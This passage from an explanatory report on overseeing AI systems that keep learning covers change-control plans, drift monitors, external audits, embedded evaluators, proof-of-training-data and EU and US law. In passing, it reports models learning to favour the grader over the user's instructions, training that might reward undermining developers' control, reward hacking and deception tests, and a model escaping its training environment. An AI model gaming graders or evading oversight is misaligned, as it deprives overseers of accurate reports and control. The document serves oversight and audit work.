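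*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current edition of the FDA's guidance on devices with AI, recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the maker will develop, check and introduce them, and their likely effects. The December 2024 edition explains these parts in more detail. The description of modifications should list a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. The modification protocol covers data, retraining, tests with pass marks set in advance, and how the maker will install updates and inform users. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks and how the maker will control the risks.

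A plan of this kind for the robot guide might let it adjust its walking speed to its owner, between 0.8 and 1.4 metres per second. This could be dangerous even if the way it decides when to leave the kerb stays frozen. A road 11.2 metres wide takes eight seconds to cross at the higher speed but 14 at the lower, so a slow walker who set off in a ten-second gap in traffic would still be in the road when it closed. A good impact assessment would reveal this, and the plan would then have to tie the required gap to the walking speed.

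The robot's adjustment would be local (it differs from one robot to another) and automatic (no person reviews it first). FDA allows plans to include both kinds of change. The maker should describe which conditions call for local changes. The agency says only that it "will consider" automatic changes, which add complexity, and suggests that makers set clear boundaries on them. A plan must also keep the device within its intended use, so a robot approved for pavements could not learn to cross streets.

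The starting point for the limits matters as much as their size, so the maker has to measure the total change since the version that the assessor tested. If the rule for the impatient owner's robot allowed the accepted gap to shrink by 0.2 seconds a day, the gap would still fall from ten seconds to about six without any day's change exceeding the limit. American law has a similar safeguard for devices that qualify by comparison with one already on the market. Until the changed version of the older device has had its own review, the comparison must use that device as it was before any changes under its plan.

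The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting drift by requiring a system to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, with a new evaluation if it goes further. It would be better to measure that distance by behaviour, such as the shortest gap the robot accepts on a fixed set of simulated crossings, than by changes in the system's settings. A little training can change behaviour a great deal, as it did in the auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues.

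If an update fails the tests set in an approved plan and the maker installs it anyway, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded under American law, and the FDA can have it seized. A significant change that the plan does not cover probably needs a new application. This is the main weakness of such plans for continual learning, which is appealing because it can respond to things nobody foresaw. A maker that can predict every useful change may not need the device to learn on its own.

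The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 43, a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops, and to address any that remain. The impatient owner's robot, which steps out earlier because it did so yesterday and the owner approved, is at least close to what this rule is meant to prevent.

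### Monitoring the system in use

Another possibility is to let the system change and watch for signs that it has left the conditions under which it was approved. Fisher and colleagues propose that the system do part of this itself, by comparing what is happening with stored descriptions of how each of its components should behave and of the limits from its safety case. For instance, if a sensor reports ten times a second instead of 20, the system could rely on other sensors and alert its operator. They expect the system only to detect that it is approaching a limit and keep the problem from getting worse, not to recertify itself after a change.

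They point out that a faulty sensor is harder to notice when it reports on time but gives wrong values. Continual learning could cause the same problem. If the robot guide's estimates of vehicle speeds drift as its behaviour changes, its monitor may record a ten-second gap when the true gap is seven seconds. The monitor therefore needs measurements that the learning cannot alter, such as those from a separate radar with a fixed program.

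How soon a warning comes depends on what is monitored. Suppose drift raises the robot's rate of dangerous crossings from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. At 20 crossings a day, a dangerous one would happen on average every 500 days, so waiting for accidents or near misses would take far too long. The gap the robot accepts falls by a second in the first week, and a monitor that records it could raise the alarm then.

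A monitor can also hand control to a simpler backup system. The FAA lists this arrangement as a subject for research and asks why the backup is not the main system if it can guarantee safe behaviour. For the robot guide, the answer is that a backup which always stays on the pavement is safe but cannot help anyone cross the road. It also works only before the robot steps off the pavement, because stopping halfway across may be the most dangerous thing to do.

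The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests monitoring the inside of the network as well. If researchers knew which parts of a model produce its refusals, they could check after every update that those parts still worked, and might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. The Initiative accepts that suitable tools do not exist, since current methods describe a fixed network and cannot yet follow its parts through thousands of updates.

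Guide dog schools rely on people for this, and visit a working team when the client asks or the school sees a need. That works when a handler notices that the dog has begun to ignore kerbs. It would work badly for the robot with the impatient owner, who has no reason to call anyone because the robot is doing exactly what she wants. The maker would need to use the robot's own records to decide when a visit was due.

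### Assessing how the system updates itself

The FAA concludes that qualifying every version of a learning AI is impossible, so assurance has to address the learning itself. Even an assessor who judges only the product then has to examine the updating procedure, because that procedure is part of the product.

For robots that ask a person for help and learn from the answer, Kolhar wants testers to check separately that the robot recognises when it is unsure and that it learns from the correction safely and accurately. Every human intervention should be logged, since it may show where the policy is weak. For robots that learn by trial and error, he wants engineers to state the safety limits on learning mathematically and verify them, because tests alone are not enough. In his experience, the hardest part is agreeing beforehand on what safe exploration means for a particular machine.

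Such verification is easy if the procedure is simple. If a line of conventional code sets the minimum accepted gap at the owner's crossing time plus two seconds, no sequence of pushes on the handle can lower the gap below that limit, provided the crossing time and the vehicles' speeds are measured correctly. Verification is much harder if the updates change a whole network in which no setting represents the gap. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore suggests building systems with a stable part for safety and a separate part that learns. The walking speed example shows that the assessor must still check how the two parts affect each other.

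When proof isn't feasible, the maker can test the procedure on simulated owners. It could create 300 of them, including impatient owners, slow ones and ones who try to mislead the robot, and give each a copy of the robot that learns for a simulated year. At 20 crossings a day and 20 seconds of computing per crossing, simulating a year takes about 41 hours, and all 300 copies can run at once. The maker would then test every copy, including on conditions its owner never met, such as trams. If all 300 passed, the maker could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such owners would end up with a robot that fails the tests.

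This result applies only to owners like the simulated ones. Real people may find ways to influence the robot that the designers did not think of, so the maker should also keep a log of what each robot learned and when. Without it, investigators would struggle to tell whether the original training, later learning or both caused an accident. The log would also let the maker return a robot to its last safe version.

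Regulators are not yet ready to approve the most safety-critical systems on this basis. The FAA made assurance methods for learning AI a lower priority and expected them to remain at the earliest stage of research for more than three years from 2024. It also thought such systems might need new rules, such as rules on active monitoring or repeated certification. Until the assurance methods exist, makers can still improve their robots through the tested, frozen releases that Winfield's reader proposed.

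## How outsiders can check training, and what the law requires

Nearly all evidence about training comes from the developer. The maker of a robot that learns in use keeps the log of what the robot learned, and a company that trains a language model decides what to record and who may see it. Both have a commercial interest in looking careful. Outsiders can check this evidence in several ways, which differ mainly in how much an outsider must still take on trust.

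### From published documents to checkpoints

Outsiders must take the most on trust when they rely on published documents. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, records that OpenAI names GPTBot as the program that collects web pages for training and explains how website owners can block it. Owners can check this against their sites' visitor logs. But outsiders can't tell from this disclosure which pages the model learned from or what was rewarded in later training.

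Reviewers learn more from internal records and interviews. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Existing documents are useful because their writers probably did not have an outside reviewer in mind. Interviewers can ask about what the documents leave out. The company still influences which documents and people the reviewer sees.

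A reviewer with this kind of access can reach a different conclusion from the developer. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

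Readers could check little of the related work, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Both reviews were about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so they show how access works but not whether any training run was safe.

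An outsider with the data and checkpoints can run new tests instead of asking questions. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), earlier joint work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly put the grader's preferences ahead of the user's instructions as reinforcement learning continues. Nobody could have measured that trend on the finished model alone. An assessor with the robot guide's training data could count the crossings on rainy nights without relying on the maker's count. The assessor would still have to trust that the data and checkpoints belonged to the robot on sale.

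### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The higher the level, the more the auditors see and the less they rely on what the company tells them:

| Level | What the auditors examine and rely on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline |
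| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more unpublished information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors' access can include the model's internals, the training process, the use of computing power, records of management decisions and interviews with staff. It should be proportionate to the scope of the audit and the level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team read very sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

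An audit at either of the two levels feasible now cannot rule out that a determined company has falsified its training record. It is better suited to finding honest mistakes, like the grading errors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to include its assumptions and to expire when they no longer hold.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have relevant experience, but their organisations would gain work and influence if companies adopted the proposal.

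### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI had already described outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to work inside a company because many risks depend as much on its procedures and controls as on its model. An evaluator with only the model cannot find out, for instance, whether monitoring covers every place the company uses the model.

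Anthropic was the first to begin, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the design of its network). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

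Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the third, which gives the most access. Evaluators in the first tier, such as SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can receive checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire will analyse the inside of models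 during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff improve them.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the researchers will see results from reinforcement learning runs, with the rewards and any available written reasoning, and can send questions to intermediate checkpoints. This follows the approach in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims. One such claim is that training did not reward subversion, which no test of the finished model could settle alone.

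The access is narrower than an employee's. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

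Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and the investigations but concludes that the arrangement does not meet the pledge OpenAI's chief executive made in September. That seems correct, since an employee can normally talk to colleagues without a list of approved names. For checking training, though, the records may matter more than the conversations, because interviews can't reveal a mistake the staff have missed, such as the larger of Anthropic's grading errors.

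### Rerunning part of the training

Even an evaluator inside the company may have to trust that the record is genuine. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a technical check called proof-of-training-data, with which a developer can convince a verifier that a particular history of training produced a particular model. Suppose the maker of the robot guide divides its two million simulated crossings into 1,000 segments. The check would then work as follows:

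1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint after each segment and keeps the data in the order of use, along with the training program and the random seed.
2. The developer computes a hash of each item and gives the hashes to the verifier. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the item changes. It reveals practically nothing about the contents, but the developer can no longer alter the record without the verifier noticing.
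3. After training, the developer opens the record. The verifier compares it with the hashes and confirms that the last checkpoint is the model on sale.
4. The verifier chooses some segments that the developer could not predict. For each one, the verifier loads the checkpoint from the start of the segment, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

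The developer also has to commit to the random seed in advance. Otherwise it could train a network on secret data and present the result as a random starting point.

Rerunning a tenth of the segments takes the verifier about a tenth of the original computing. If the developer falsified ten of the 1,000 segments, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the verifier would have to rerun about 26 per cent of the segments. The verifier could rerun all the training for a small policy like Milo's, but rerunning a quarter of a large language model's training could be very expensive.

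Choi and colleagues therefore add a test that needs less computation. A language model does unusually well for a while on examples it has just trained on. The verifier samples examples from every segment and checks whether the model's error on them is lower at the checkpoint after the segment than at the one before it. If it isn't, the developer may have claimed data it never used, and the verifier can choose that segment for a rerun. It is less clear how well this would work for a robot that learns by trial and error, because its data come from its own attempts rather than a fixed set of examples to memorise.

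Together, the tests can expose a developer who skipped data it claimed to have used, or who combined checkpoints from two training runs and presented them as one. They are much worse at detecting a small amount of secretly added data. Repeating the training rarely produces exactly the same settings, as Chang and colleagues found when they retrained a language model with the same seed, so the verifier has to accept a close match. A few hidden examples might change the settings by less than the difference the verifier allows.

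A genuine record can also describe harmful training, as in the subliminal learning experiment, where the training data were numbers that looked harmless. A valid history of one model does not prove that the company is not training another elsewhere. Someone would have to account for the company's computing power to find that out.

For reinforcement learning, the verifier also has to check that the recorded attempts came from the right checkpoint and that the stated rule produced the recorded rewards. The first check involves rerunning the checkpoint in the simulator with the same seed. These checks would strengthen the simple inspection that Redwood Research recommended for grading errors, because the developer could not have altered the sampled record afterwards.

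Newer work has made exact repetition more practical. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) has two or more computers carry out the same training. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they diverged, then the first operation within that step that differed, and repeats only that operation. The software fixes the order of the arithmetic so that different processors give identical results, so no tolerance is needed. But someone has to pay for the whole training at least twice, and at least one of the computers must do the training correctly.

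A developer that wants to keep its data private could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything else about it. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with ten million settings. Large language models have thousands of times as many settings and train for far more steps. For now, it is more realistic to rerun segments of their training in a secure facility that both sides trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still judged that the two highest assurance levels, where such techniques would be most useful, needed further research and pilots.

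### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document training and gives some outsiders a right to examine it. Providers of high-risk systems must describe their training methods, where the training data came from, and how they selected, labelled and cleaned that data. They must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The training data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

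When the Act requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, Annex VII gives it full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant, as far as the assessment requires. The assessor can access "the training and trained models", including their settings, only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request. If a system fails the assessment because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again.

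These rights often don't apply, because the Act lets providers do their own assessments for most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as screening job applicants. Outside assessment is mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need it under other laws. Public authorities that supervise the market can still demand the documentation and the training data.

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, such as large language models. Their providers must document the training process, the main design choices, what the model is trained to optimise, where the data came from and the amount of computation used. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks, including those that arise from development.

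The Act's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific about timing. Signatories agree to run lighter evaluations during development at points they set in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power. They also agree to involve independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when they cannot find qualified ones.

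The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system:

| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market then |
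| European Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Act mainly regulates products. It generally exempts research and development before a system or model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A robot guide that practises on a public street could therefore fall under the Act before anyone buys it. If a language model escapes from its training environment and the company then abandons the model, much of the Act may never apply.

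### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they manage risks from using their models internally. The law does not require them to commission an audit.

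The California law uses the amount of training to define whom it covers, but most of its duties concern a model's release or internal use. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this law and the European code. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state law gives an outside auditor a right to see the training data or checkpoints.

Courts may be able to obtain records that auditors cannot, because a court in a civil case can order a company to hand over relevant documents. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But court orders of this kind usually come after the harm, so they help to explain a training run rather than to decide whether it should go ahead.

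### Objections to outside checks

Companies object that details of training are valuable trade secrets. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's study on this ground. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what speeds up Anthropic's research would speed up others' research too. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and possible buyers under controlled terms.

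That answer works best when auditors have agreed methods. Readers of a company's accounts can rely on figures they have not checked partly because accountants follow common rules. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that the field cannot develop standards if it has to rely on judgements nobody can inspect. Her objection applies more strongly to broad conclusions about a model's intentions than to simple facts about its training. For example, an auditor can establish whether the grader saw the model's reasoning, and most readers could accept the answer without seeing the transcripts.

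Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk, because each of them is one more target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and computers, so that sensitive material never leaves the company.

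Few people can do this work. METR is an evaluator for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. If it misses a type of fault in one company's training, it may well miss the same type in the other's. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme to increase the number of auditors without lowering standards. Large consulting firms could add staff more quickly, but they are more likely to have other business with the companies they assess.

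An auditor that depends on a client for future contracts has a reason to be lenient, even if the audit agreement guarantees freedom to publish. For example, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties.

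Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profit evaluators that would use their own funding, so the company would not pay them but would still control their access. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want new ways of paying for audits and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. For example, that body could choose the auditors and pay them from a common fund that developers pay into. Developers would still pay for the audits, but a developer could not replace an auditor who found something wrong with its training.
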